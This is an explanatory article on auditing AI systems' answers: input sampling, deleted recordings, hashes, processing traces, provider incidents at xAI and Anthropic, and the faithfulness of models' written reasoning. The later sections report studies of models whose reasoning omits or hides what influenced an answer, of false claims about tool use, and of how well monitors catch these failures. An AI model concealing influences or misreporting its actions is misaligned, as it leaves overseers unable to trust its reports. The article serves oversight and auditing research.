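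Missing frames explain only part of this gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better at 16 frames a second than at five. For the open models tested at eight frames a second, human reviewers judged that the frames contained enough evidence to answer at least 278 of the 300 sampled questions, but the models answered only 21 to 32 per cent of those correctly. An auditor who finds that the key frame reached the model has ruled out only one explanation for a wrong answer.

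As with still images, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model received the evidence. After Liu and colleagues removed the frames showing the key events, one model, Qwen3.6-27B, still answered 15.7 per cent of questions correctly, down from 30.7 per cent.

The sampling rate can also change the result when an AI model reviews the video. In *LabInstruct* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same AI-generated videos of laboratory procedures an average score of 22.6 at two frames a second and 35.2 at eight. Gemini 3.7 Flash's scores varied little, ranging from 34.5 to 36.3. A company that uses a model to check its safety footage could therefore get a different pass rate by changing only the sampling rate.

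An auditor needs the original video as well as the 600 frames. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content is visible only in how the picture changes over time. Three people identified about 95 per cent of them at 20 or 30 frames a second and none at one frame a second. The four models tested scored zero at every rate. These videos are an extreme case, but they show how an auditor given only the sampled frames can miss an event for the same reason the model did.

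It can be hard to find out which frames of a video the model received. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), a study of how well models count events in videos, reports the rate at which its researchers supplied frames, but cautions that this doesn't cover undocumented processing inside the service. Google's newer "agentic" mode makes this harder, because the model chooses which parts of a video to load, at what frame rate and resolution, and sometimes reads a transcript instead of looking at the frames. The response lists each request for material, but in Google's example each entry has only an identifier and a signature, not the times of the segments loaded. The older mode, with its fixed frame rate, is easier to audit and so better suited to cases where a dispute is likely, although Google states that the agentic mode uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens on long videos.

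### When the recording no longer exists

In the cases so far, an auditor with the original could find the error. This is often impossible in medical transcription. Software transcribes a consultation and drafts a note for the patient's record, and some products then delete the audio.

A speech transcript may contain words that nobody said. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Roughly 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers classed 38 per cent of these invented passages as harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Invented passages were more common for speakers who paused for longer, and many of the recordings came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

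The tests date from 2023, and OpenAI plans to withdraw Whisper from its interface in February 2027. Newer systems may well do better. But if the clinic's transcriber performed as Whisper did in the tests, about 100 of its 10,000 messages a year would contain invented text.

In October 2024, the Associated Press (AP) reported that some 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. The company told the AP that it erased the original audio for data safety. Clinicians had to check and approve each note. Recordings of consultations are highly sensitive, which is a good reason to delete them, and privacy law may favour doing so.

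But once the audio is deleted, an invented sentence in the transcript looks just like a real one, and nobody can run a better transcriber on the recording to check. The finished note usually agrees with the transcript, but that doesn't show the transcript is accurate, because the software wrote the note from it. The clinician who approved the note may remember the conversation that afternoon but probably won't a year later. Police reports drafted from body-camera audio are easier to check because the footage normally survives.

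Deleting the recordings also prevents the clinic from measuring how often its transcriber makes mistakes. The managers could hire someone to check 200 random transcripts, but that person would have nothing to check them against. A clinic that won't keep every recording could keep a random sample, with the patients' consent, and delete the rest after the period in which most complaints arrive. The clinic could use the sample to estimate the error rate, but the sample wouldn't help a patient whose own recording had been deleted.

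### What to keep

For a single disputed answer, an auditor needs five things.

| Evidence | At the clinic | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | The photo and recording as they arrived from the phone | Whether the patient said that the mole had bled |
| Derived input | The smaller photo and the transcript | What the model had to work with |
| Conversion settings | Image size and compression; name, version and language setting of the transcriber | Whether a conversion caused the error |
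| A link between them | Request number 58213, stored with every file | Whether these files belong to this answer |
| Delivered output | The message as the app displayed it | What advice the patient received |

Cloud companies already sell much of what this requires. Google Cloud's *Collect and view multimodal prompts and responses* explains how to save images, audio, video and documents in a storage area, with log entries that point to them. A pointer is useful only while both the log entry and the file exist, so Google Cloud recommends keeping the files for as long as the log. It keeps logs for 30 days by default, so an entry from 3 March would have disappeared on 2 April, possibly before the clinic's patient complained.

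This kind of storage captures what the customer's software sends and receives, but not any conversion that happens earlier on the patient's phone or later on the provider's servers. For images, the customer can avoid resizing on the provider's servers by shrinking each picture to the permitted size before sending it, and saving that copy. Anthropic publishes the code for calculating the right dimensions and offers a setting that makes its service return an error for an oversized image instead of shrinking it. The saved copy is then the picture the model received, apart from blank padding at the edges and routine format changes.

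### What a hash can and cannot prove

Keeping all these files takes space and creates privacy risks, so an organisation might delete them and keep only their hashes. SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns any file into a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one pixel gives a different one.

If the patient still has the photo, the auditor can compare its hash with the one the clinic stored. A match shows, for practical purposes, that the photo is identical to the file the stored hash was made from. The auditor can check the recording the same way and, if a copy on the patient's phone matches, listen to it for the disputed words.

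If every copy of the recording is gone, the hash can't show whether the patient said "has" or "hasn't", because it is far too short to contain the speech. A 3-megabyte file holds 24 million bits, so there are 2<sup>24,000,000</sup> possible files of that size but only 2<sup>256</sup> possible hashes. On average, 2<sup>23,999,744</sup> files share each hash. A match is still convincing, because no known method can find even two files with the same hash. But there is no way to work backwards from the hash to the one file the patient sent.

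Content that someone can guess is an exception. If a deleted file contained only "yes" or "no", an auditor could hash both words and see which one matched. This doesn't work for a recording, because even one person saying the same sentence twice produces different files.

A failed match proves much less than a successful one. Phones and apps often compress a photo again when they send it, which changes the file's hash even though the picture looks the same. If the clinic hashed only its smaller copy, the patient's original won't match. To show that the two pictures are of the same mole, the clinic would have to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and hope to reproduce the file exactly. It can avoid this by storing one hash of the photo as it arrived and another of the version sent to the model.

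## Which steps between input and output need a record?

Suppose the clinic did keep the photo, the recording, the transcript and the message. A dermatologist looks at the photo, sees a notched edge, and says the patient needed an appointment within days rather than another photo in four weeks. The auditor now knows the advice was wrong, but not which step caused the error. The clinic has to update its documents if the assistant followed an outdated guideline, whereas someone has to repair the software if the photo never reached the model.

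To find the fault, the auditor needs a processing record, which lists the steps between input and output in time order. Software usually stores it as a tree, with the request and its case number at the root. Each step has its own number, a start and end time, and the number of the larger step it belongs to. Engineers call the tree a trace and each step a span. The numbers are needed because a busy server works on many requests at once, and the times alone wouldn't show which steps belonged to which patient.

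### The clinic's record

A compact record for request 58213 might look like this. It would link to the pictures, the recording and the longer texts, which would be stored separately.

| Step | Time | What the record holds | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receive files | 09:14:05 | Photo, 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, hash 9e41…; recording, 9 seconds, hash 03bd… | What did the system receive? |
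| 1.1 Shrink photo | 09:14:06 | Succeeded; 1,600 × 1,200 pixels, hash 7c2a… | What did the system receive? |
| 1.2 Transcribe recording | 09:14:06 | Transcriber version 3.1; transcript | What did the system receive? |
| 2. Draft advice | 09:14:12 | Steps 2.1 to 2.4 | |
| 2.1 Retrieve guideline | 09:14:12 | Search text; one passage from version 5 of the guideline, word for word | What did the answer rest on? |
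| 2.2 Look up history | 09:14:14 | Patient database answered; no earlier skin cancer | What did the answer rest on? |
| 2.3 Cut close-up | 09:14:16 | Position in photo; 400 × 400 pixels, hash b510… | What did the answer rest on? |
| 2.4 Call model | 09:14:22 | Instructions, version 12; asked for "skin-assistant", answered by "skin-assistant-2026-02-10"; settings; pictures 7c2a… and b510…; draft | Which system and settings produced it? |
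| 3. Filter draft | 09:14:27 | Rules, version 6; passed; text unchanged | What did the user get? |
| 4. Nurse's review | 09:31:40 | Approved | Who checked it? |
| 5. Send message | 09:31:42 | Text as the app displayed it | What did the user get? |

One of the pictures in the model call has the same hash as the picture produced by the shrinking step, so the photo wasn't lost between the two steps.

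This record suggests the model was at fault, because it described a notched edge as smooth despite having the current guideline and two usable pictures. Three other faults could have led to the same bad advice, but each would have left a different record.

| Cause | What would differ from the record above |
|---|---|
| Outdated guideline | Step 2.1 holds a passage from version 4, which the clinic replaced in February |
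| Failed image step | Step 1.1 ends in an error and step 2.4 lists no pictures, or the close-up from step 2.3 shows clear skin beside the mole |
| Changed instruction | Step 2.4 has version 13 of the instructions, in use since 2 March, with a new line about avoiding unnecessary appointments |
| Model error | Nothing; every input is in order and the draft is still wrong |

The clinic's six-line log could be identical in all four cases.

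Some of these findings are firmer than others. An auditor can see directly that a picture is missing, but can only conclude "model error" by ruling out the other causes in the record, and a fault in something the record doesn't cover would also look like model error. Using an old guideline may also turn out to be harmless, as it would be if versions 4 and 5 gave the same advice about darkening moles. When the versions differ, rerunning the request with the right one can help show whether the mix-up mattered.

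### What to store at each step

Most models receive standing instructions that the user never sees. The provider writes some, and the deployer may add others, for example on how cautious to be or how long an answer may run. The record needs to include the complete text of these instructions as the model received them. A version number is useful only if someone kept that version. Since the text rarely changes, the clinic can store each version once and include the hash of the version used in each case's record.

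Retrieval software usually splits documents into passages and gives the model the few that best match a search. A link to the guideline is therefore poor evidence of what the model received. The document may have changed since March, and even an unchanged document doesn't show which passages the search returned. For example, one page might tell clinicians to wait four weeks and the next might make an exception for bleeding moles. If the search returned only the first page, the model never received the exception. The record should hold the search text, the passages as they read then, and the result of any permission check, which was missing in ISACA's executive-pay example.

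For a tool call, an auditor needs both the request and the result. If the assistant looks up the patient's history and the database doesn't respond, a poorly written program may return an empty list to the model. The model may then write that the patient has no history of skin cancer, as it would after a successful search that found nothing. An error code in the record distinguishes the two cases. The record of tool calls also lets an auditor check statements in the output about what the model did, including the false statements about tools that OpenAI counts as deception.

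If the system cuts a close-up from a photo, the record should contain the close-up and its position in the original. A close-up that missed the mole would explain why the output described "an even colour and a smooth edge".

Each time a filter checks a draft, the log should record the version of the filter's rules, its decision, and the text before and after. This includes drafts the filter passes, because otherwise an auditor can't tell whether it approved a draft or wasn't running.

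Finally, the record of the model call should give the name of the model that answered, which may be more specific than the name the software requested. It should also include the settings, such as the randomness and the maximum answer length, and the reason the model stopped. If it stopped at the length limit, the missing ending might have been the warning to call about bleeding. Any written reasoning the provider supplies belongs in this record too, though its value as evidence is a separate question.

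### How two companies traced a changed instruction

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X, produced offensive messages in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced them to a software update on 7 July. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update reactivated a set of discarded instructions for 16 hours.

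The company's engineers then looked for the instructions that had caused the problem by using ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines they identified. Few reviewers would have flagged the one that told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging, or the one that told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

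xAI had already changed its record-keeping after an earlier incident. On 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company's answer, as VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports, was to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change. But the July fault came in through a code update, so a history of edits to the prompt might not have shown it. A copy of the full text sent to the model with each reply would have contained the old lines from the start. For this reason, an auditor should ask for the text as the software assembled it, and not only for the template.

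Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a more tangled case from spring 2026. Users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic found three separate causes, none of them in the models themselves:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
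- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. A processing record would have contained evidence of all three causes, which a log of questions and answers would have left out. Claude Code sends the reasoning setting with its requests to the model, the requests hit by the bug included a command to discard all but the latest block of reasoning, and the length limit was in the standing instructions.

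Even with the evidence, tracing the bug took more than a week, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic discovered its effect only by removing lines from the instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. As at xAI, engineers needed the exact text to know what to remove, but they also had to rerun the system to find out which lines mattered.

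Both companies could look up who had changed what in their own products. A clinic's case record would show that version 13 was in use on 3 March without showing who wrote it or why. Ojewale and colleagues would therefore version prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules, record who made each change and when, and keep approvals in the same audit trail. The auditor can then trace a case to the change and to the person who approved it.

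### What the common format leaves out

Companies can use an existing layout for these records. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common names for the data that programs emit about their own operation, so that one company's tools can read another's records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. The April 2026 version distinguishes between data that software should normally record when available and data that it should record only if someone opts in.

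| Step | Normally recorded | Recorded only on request |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Model asked for, model that answered, randomness and length settings, token counts, reason for stopping, response number | Standing instructions, messages sent, messages returned |
| Retrieval | Data source, any error | Search text, documents found |
| Tool call | Tool name, call number, any error | What the model asked the tool, what the tool returned |

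With the default settings, the clinic would record which model answered and why it stopped but none of the text, which is nearly the reverse of its six-line log. OpenTelemetry leaves out content because content is often large and sensitive. For live systems with heavy traffic or private data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping references to it in the trace. Google Cloud's separate storage for photos and recordings works this way. It also keeps the standing instructions, and its log entries include the trace and span numbers.

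The separate fields for the requested model and the model that responded are especially useful. In OpenTelemetry's example, a program requests "gpt-4" and gets a response from "gpt-4-0613". If a provider moves the general name to a newer model, the second field changes even though the deployer's software doesn't, but only if the provider reports the specific name. The field for the provider's name is less reliable, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to other companies' models.

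Opting in to everything would still leave gaps. For each retrieved document, the conventions specify only an identifier and a relevance score, so the clinic might learn that its assistant used "doc_123" but not what that document contained on 3 March. The general list of settings has no field for reasoning effort, the setting Anthropic changed on 4 March. The eight kinds of operation in the conventions include chat, retrieval and running a tool, but not shrinking a photo, filtering a draft or a nurse's approval. The software company would have to add records of those steps itself.

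The format is also unsettled. OpenTelemetry gave the AI conventions their own repository in May 2026, and TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a vendor article from August, notes that they were still in development. Existing software should keep using the older names unless someone switches it over, so two products in one clinic may use different names for the same thing. An auditor would then need to search for both names to find all the records.

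### What happens inside the provider's service

The software company can record what it sends to a rented model and what comes back, but not which server handled the request, how the provider converted an image after it arrived, or what the provider's own instructions and filters did.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults at that level that overlapped in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. It affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August. People who tried again often got the same wrong server, because the system tended to keep a conversation on the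 server where it had started.

The other two faults changed how the model chose its words. The first occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which anyone could see in a log. The second sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. This depended on unrelated factors, including whether engineers had their debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

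The deployer's processing record for a misrouted request would probably have looked normal, with the right model name, instructions and settings. An auditor working by elimination would have blamed the model. "Model error" in a deployer's record means only that the fault lay somewhere on the provider's side.

The provider, Anthropic, had trouble too. It had no clear way to connect the complaints to its recent changes, and didn't at first link the jump in complaints on 29 August to that day's traffic change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Users helped by reporting specific changes and examples of odd behaviour. A deployer with good records is well placed to supply such reports, since it can give the exact time and response number of each bad answer for the provider to compare with its own history of changes.

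Ojewale and colleagues suggest a more formal link between the provider's and deployer's records. The provider would publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model version and the hashes of important files. The deployer would store this reference with the case. An auditor could then confirm that the two records belong together without seeing the provider's secrets.

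A newer format, TRACE, relies on hardware to authenticate the record. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), it links an AI agent's software, policies and tools to the environment in which they ran. This could establish whether an approved version was running, but an approved version can still have bugs. Proof that Anthropic's servers were running the intended code would not have exposed the fault that dropped the most probable word, because the fault was in that code.

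### Too much to read

Recording all these steps might produce more than an auditor can review. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a long-running system can produce millions of records. According to the data company Snowflake, agents leave longer and bulkier traces than ordinary software, and teams often keep only a sample or discard data, then find gaps when they need the data most. Snowflake has an interest in the problem because it sells a product for storing such data, but a simple calculation also points to large volumes. The clinic's 11 entries per request come to 110,000 a year, and an agent that works for hours could produce thousands in a single case.

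An auditor investigating one complaint can use the case number to find the 11 relevant entries and ignore the rest. For everything else, the clinic can decide what to record by listing the failures that would matter most and noting which entry would look different if each one happened. For the four causes of bad advice, it needs to record the retrieved passage, the pictures that reached the model, the instructions, and the model's name and settings. The server's memory use would probably be the same in all four cases, so this exercise gives no reason to keep it for years. Ojewale and colleagues similarly want enough detail to recognise when a configuration change plausibly explains a change in results, but not every minor setting.

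A list like this covers only the failures that someone thought of. Anyone at Anthropic probably wouldn't have listed "loses its reasoning after an hour's break" in advance. The best protection is to keep the complete request sent to the model, including settings, even if nobody has a use for it yet, because many unforeseen faults in the steps before the model will leave some trace in that request.

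To save space, the clinic could keep only a random sample of these records once most complaints have arrived, as it might with its recordings. Keeping only the cases in which a step failed or a filter intervened would be riskier, because that would leave out request 58213, where every step was recorded as successful.

Full records also help people who haven't complained. If the auditor had found version 4 of the guideline in this patient's record, they could have searched for other patients whose advice was based on that version after the February change, and the clinic could have called them.

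## Can the model's written reasoning be used as evidence?

An auditor who arrives at "model error" by ruling out everything else in the clinic's record still doesn't know why the model described a notched edge as smooth. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and that text seems to offer the explanation. For request 58213, it might have read:

> The patient says the mole has got darker. The guideline recommends an appointment for darkening moles, but the instructions are to avoid unnecessary appointments. The edge looks smooth, so another photo in four weeks should be enough.

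An auditor would want the model's written reasoning because it is in plain English and appears to identify the instruction that led to the bad advice. The auditor can rely on it only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to its answer.

A model generates both its written reasoning, also called its chain of thought, and its answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones. The reasoning can therefore affect the answer, and models do better on hard problems when they write it. But developers train models mainly to produce good answers, and an accurate account of how the model reached them is at best a by-product. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares written reasoning to the numbers inside a neural network. Training shapes both to help produce the output, and the main difference is that people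 can read the reasoning. If writing down an influence on the answer wouldn't improve the answer, the model may well leave it out.

### What providers release

Most customers of the big AI companies can't get the full text.

| Models | Full reasoning | Readable summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's recent Claude models | No | On request | With each block of reasoning |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | No | On request | On request |
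| Google's Gemini | No | Sometimes | With each step of reasoning |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

Customers cannot get the raw text of the model's reasoning under any setting, according to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*. By default, recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return a block with an empty text field and a "signature", which contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Customers can change a setting to receive a summary as well. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable way around this, because several of the models may refuse.

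OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI does report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. In one of its examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning that the customer couldn't read. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host its open models to return the full reasoning text by default.

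Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that a summary may be empty even when the model has reasoned, for example because the model's internal representations of images may have no text equivalent. An auditor investigating a case about a photo may therefore have no written record of the most relevant reasoning.

Anthropic also uses a different model to write the summary, so the clinic would have a second model's account of the first model's written reasoning. Similarly, a voice system's transcript may come from a model that played no part in the answer. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could omit the clause about avoiding unnecessary appointments, which is only a few words long, and still look complete.

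The software company has to turn summaries on before anything goes wrong, and it should store the encrypted block with the case. Nobody at the clinic can read the block, but Anthropic's servers can decrypt it. Anthropic could therefore in principle open it for an investigation, although its documentation offers no such service. An auditor should also distinguish an empty block, which means the model reasoned but the text is hidden, from a missing one, which may mean the model answered a simple request without reasoning.

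### The case for reading it

Some faults, such as GPT-5.2's false claims about its tools, are much easier to find in the reasoning than in the answer. Anwar and colleagues cite work from 2025 by Bowen Baker, Benjamin Arnav, Melody Guan and their respective colleagues. In that work, monitors often did substantially better with the reasoning than with the prompt or output alone.

Sometimes the reasoning plainly contradicts the answer. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels had to be a given colour before the object counted as that colour. They also showed the models line drawings with a controlled amount of colouring and asked what colour each object was. In one case, GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50 per cent and its reasoning described the apple as predominantly white, but it answered "red". A prompt-response log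 would contain only the wrong answer, whereas the reasoning shows that the model described the drawing correctly and then did not apply its own threshold.

GPT-5-mini broke its stated rule in nearly 60 per cent of cases involving objects with a strong colour association. The stated rules also changed with the picture. The average threshold given by a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 30 per cent for uncoloured drawings of such objects to over 60 per cent for fully coloured ones. So if the clinic's assistant writes that it always recommends an appointment for an irregular edge, the auditor would have to check other cases to find out whether it does.

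### Right answers with wrong steps

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a reviewer gains by reading a model's steps instead of just checking its conclusion. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions. The models had to set out their work in numbered steps for a reader, so the solutions are not the hidden reasoning that providers withhold. The researchers used annotations from physicists and a separate debate between AI models to determine whether each final answer was right and where the first false step occurred.

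Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound and 83 had a wrong answer. The other 24 reached the right answer but contained an error. Checking only the final answers against an answer key will miss all 24.

Eight AI monitors read the steps without an answer key. On average, they flagged about half of the 24, but they also flagged about a third of the sound solutions. Results varied widely between monitors. Claude Fable 5 flagged 73 per cent of all the flawed solutions and only 4 per cent of the sound ones, while a small DeepSeek model flagged nearly everything.

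Most of the 24 errors were minor. In eight cases, the model made the error while exploring an idea or corrected it before the end. Seven errors were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation that didn't change the conclusion. In the remaining two, the model's argument didn't support the right answer it gave.

One of those two concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The task was to determine whether a resonance frequency, the last of three listed quantities, would rise or fall. The model's answer was that it would fall because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass, so the model's answer was correct by luck.

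Two lucky answers in 237 are a reason for an auditor not to treat a right answer as proof of a good argument, or a mistake in the reasoning as proof that it affected the output, let alone made it wrong. If the clinic's assistant mentioned the wrong date for the patient's last visit, that mistake would probably have nothing to do with the mole.

Reviewers can also disagree about where an argument goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent on the exact step where it began. An audit finding that depends on the exact step needs more than one reader.

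### Reading the reasoning after learning the outcome

Most auditors will read the reasoning when they already believe the output was wrong, which can distort their reading. Yeadon and colleagues tested this effect on AI monitors by giving them an answer labelled as correct. When that answer was true, the monitors caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but they were no better at catching the 24 solutions that reached the right answer with a hidden error in the argument. Their detection rate on those 24 fell by 8 points, though that could be chance.

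The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false answer keys while leaving the solutions unchanged:

- When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the faulty solutions than they did with the true key. In 177 instances, a monitor had earlier located the first error exactly, with no key at all. In 98 of these, it now passed the solution.
- When the key contradicted a sound solution, the monitors flagged 58 points more of them. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the argument, although the steps were sound.

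The same thing could happen at the clinic. If the software company asks a model to review the reasoning and mentions that a dermatologist found the advice wrong, the model is likely to report a faulty step whether or not there is one. People may be just as suggestible, although this experiment didn't test them. The simplest precaution is to have someone read the reasoning and write down any faults before they learn what the dermatologist found.

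### When the question is about a picture

An error in a physics solution is at least visible in the text. The Mirage study showed that when a model reasons about a photo, a reader can compare its statements with the photo but can't tell whether the model based them on it.

One problem is that the model may settle on an answer before it has written much. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 open models that take both images and text. They cut off each model's reasoning after every step and measured the probability of each possible answer. The models often favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few steps, and what they wrote afterwards mostly strengthened that choice.

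If the clinic's model behaves this way, it may lean towards "harmless" from the start and then write about colour and edges to support that answer. The text would seem to reason its way to a conclusion even though the conclusion came first.

However, the later steps are sometimes useful. On maths problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as the researchers let them keep more of their reasoning, while models without this training improved very little. An auditor therefore can't assume either that the reasoning produced the answer or that the model reached the answer before writing the reasoning.

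Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also tested whether someone reading a model's reasoning can tell if its answer came from the picture or from text. They gave four of the models maths problems in which the whole question was inside the image and the only other information was a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had given a particular answer. Most of the hints pulled the models towards the wrong answer. Another model then read the reasoning and tried to identify what had influenced the answer.

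The models trained to reason mentioned the hint more often, so a reader who knew there might be a hint could often detect its effect. But a reader asked only whether the model had relied on text or on the image did badly with these models, because their long, fluent reasoning made the hint's answer look as if it came from studying the diagram. The models without such training wrote less, and their reasoning more often visibly contradicted the image, which made their reliance on text easier to spot. A stronger reader, GPT-5.4-mini, produced similar scores.

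An auditor usually doesn't know what to look for. Suppose the clinic's patient had added, "My sister's a nurse and she says it's fine." The model might base its answer on the sister's opinion and then write a paragraph about the smooth edge. Someone who suspected that the remark had influenced the answer could search for signs of it, but to anyone else the paragraph would look like a careful examination of the photo.

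### More disclosure, more errors

A model that mentions outside influences is not necessarily better at resisting them, as Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond What They Say*. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50 pictures of coloured polygons for which it gave correct answers when nothing was added. They then added marks to each picture pointing to a wrong answer, and in a further test they added a sentence supporting the same wrong answer.

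| Result on the same 50 pictures | Misleading marks only | Marks and misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Model chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 (88%) | 49 (98%) |
| Wrong answer, explanation mentioned neither cue | 40 (80%) | 6 (12%) |
| Wrong answer, explanation mentioned at least one cue | 4 (8%) | 43 (86%) |

A company that tracked only the unacknowledged errors would report an enormous improvement, from 80 to 12 per cent, while its system had got worse. This is possible because that figure combines two quantities:

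unacknowledged errors = all errors × share of errors whose explanation mentions no cue

With only the marks, the model made errors in 88 per cent of cases, and 91 per cent of its explanations for those errors were silent, which gives 80 per cent overall. With the text added, the figures were 98 per cent and 12 per cent, which gives 12 per cent overall. The overall figure fell because far fewer explanations were silent, even though the model made more errors. The added sentence gave the model another push towards the wrong answer, but it was probably easier to mention than marks in a picture.

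The explanations were also incomplete when they did mention a cue. In the second test, 49 explanations accompanied wrong answers. Of these, 35 mentioned only the text, three only the marks, five both and six neither. So 41 did not mention the marks, even though the marks alone had misled the model on 44 of the same 50 pictures in the first test.

This could mislead an investigation. An auditor who read one of the 35 explanations would naturally blame the sentence, and the company would remove it. The model would then go back to getting 44 of the 50 wrong, and its explanations would contain almost nothing to show why.

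Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tried asking the model to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues before answering. On 40 of the polygon pictures, unacknowledged errors fell from six to none, but total errors stayed at 39. On 65 photos with recoloured objects, the total error rate rose from 83 to 95 per cent. Asking a model to explain what it saw therefore gives an auditor more text to read but doesn't guarantee better answers.

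An auditor can't assume that a result from one model or task applies to another, because the pattern varied across both. On the polygons, adding the text produced more errors and fewer silent ones in three of the four open models tested. On the recoloured photos, both kinds of error increased in all four. Newer commercial models, which the researchers tested in small numbers, varied just as much. GPT-6 Luna followed the misleading cues on 19 of 22 questions about the style or similarity of pictures and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon pictures and mentioned them every time.

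### Do explanations mention what mattered?

These experiments planted misleading cues, which most photos don't contain. A fairer test of everyday use is whether an explanation mentions the ordinary things in a picture that affected the answer. Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, measured this with eight open models and more than 5,000 pairs of photos. It worked as follows:

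1. Software removed one object from a photo, such as a backpack, and filled in the gap.
2. The model answered the same question about both versions and explained its answers.
3. The researchers measured how far the removal shifted the probabilities of the possible answers.
4. They checked whether either explanation mentioned the object.

If the explanations were faithful, the models should have mentioned an object mainly when removing it changed the answer a lot. The correlation between mentions and the effect of removal would be 0 if they were unrelated, and higher the more closely they matched. For explanations written before the answer, it averaged 0.20 on one set of photos and 0.13 on the other. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation, so a mention is very weak evidence that the object mattered. Some explanations left out an object whose removal shifted the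 answer a great deal, and others mentioned one that hardly mattered.

Surprisingly, explanations written after the answer did better than those written before it, at 0.30 and 0.26. Perhaps a model that already has its answer can more easily pick out the objects that go with it. Whatever the reason, an explanation isn't more trustworthy simply because the model wrote it before the answer.

Image editing can leave traces that affect a model, so the researchers also had the editor reproduce 500 photos without removing anything. This shifted one model's answers much less than removing an object did. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could and tested explanations the models wrote on request, so built-in reasoning might do better or worse.

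Faithfulness scores in sales material can mislead buyers. On a simpler measure in the same study, the same explanations scored 0.93 and 0.90 out of 1. That measure counted a failure only if removing the object changed the model's top answer and neither explanation mentioned the object. Since most removals didn't change the top answer, nearly every explanation passed.

### Can training make reasoning more informative?

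The reply from Anwar and colleagues is that these weaknesses are not fixed. If ordinary training doesn't reward a model for writing down what a monitor needs, a developer can add training that does. Their method starts with several attempts at the same prompt, each with its own reasoning and answer, and gives each attempt a reward:

reward = (1 ÷ length of answer) × log(probability of the answer given its own reasoning ÷ average probability of the answer given the reasoning from every attempt)

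Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning but averages 0.4 across all the attempts. The ratio is 2 and the reward is positive, because the reasoning helps a reader predict the answer. Vague reasoning that would suit any answer gives a ratio of 1 and a reward of zero. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises changes in which answers follow from the same reasoning, to discourage the model from developing a private code.

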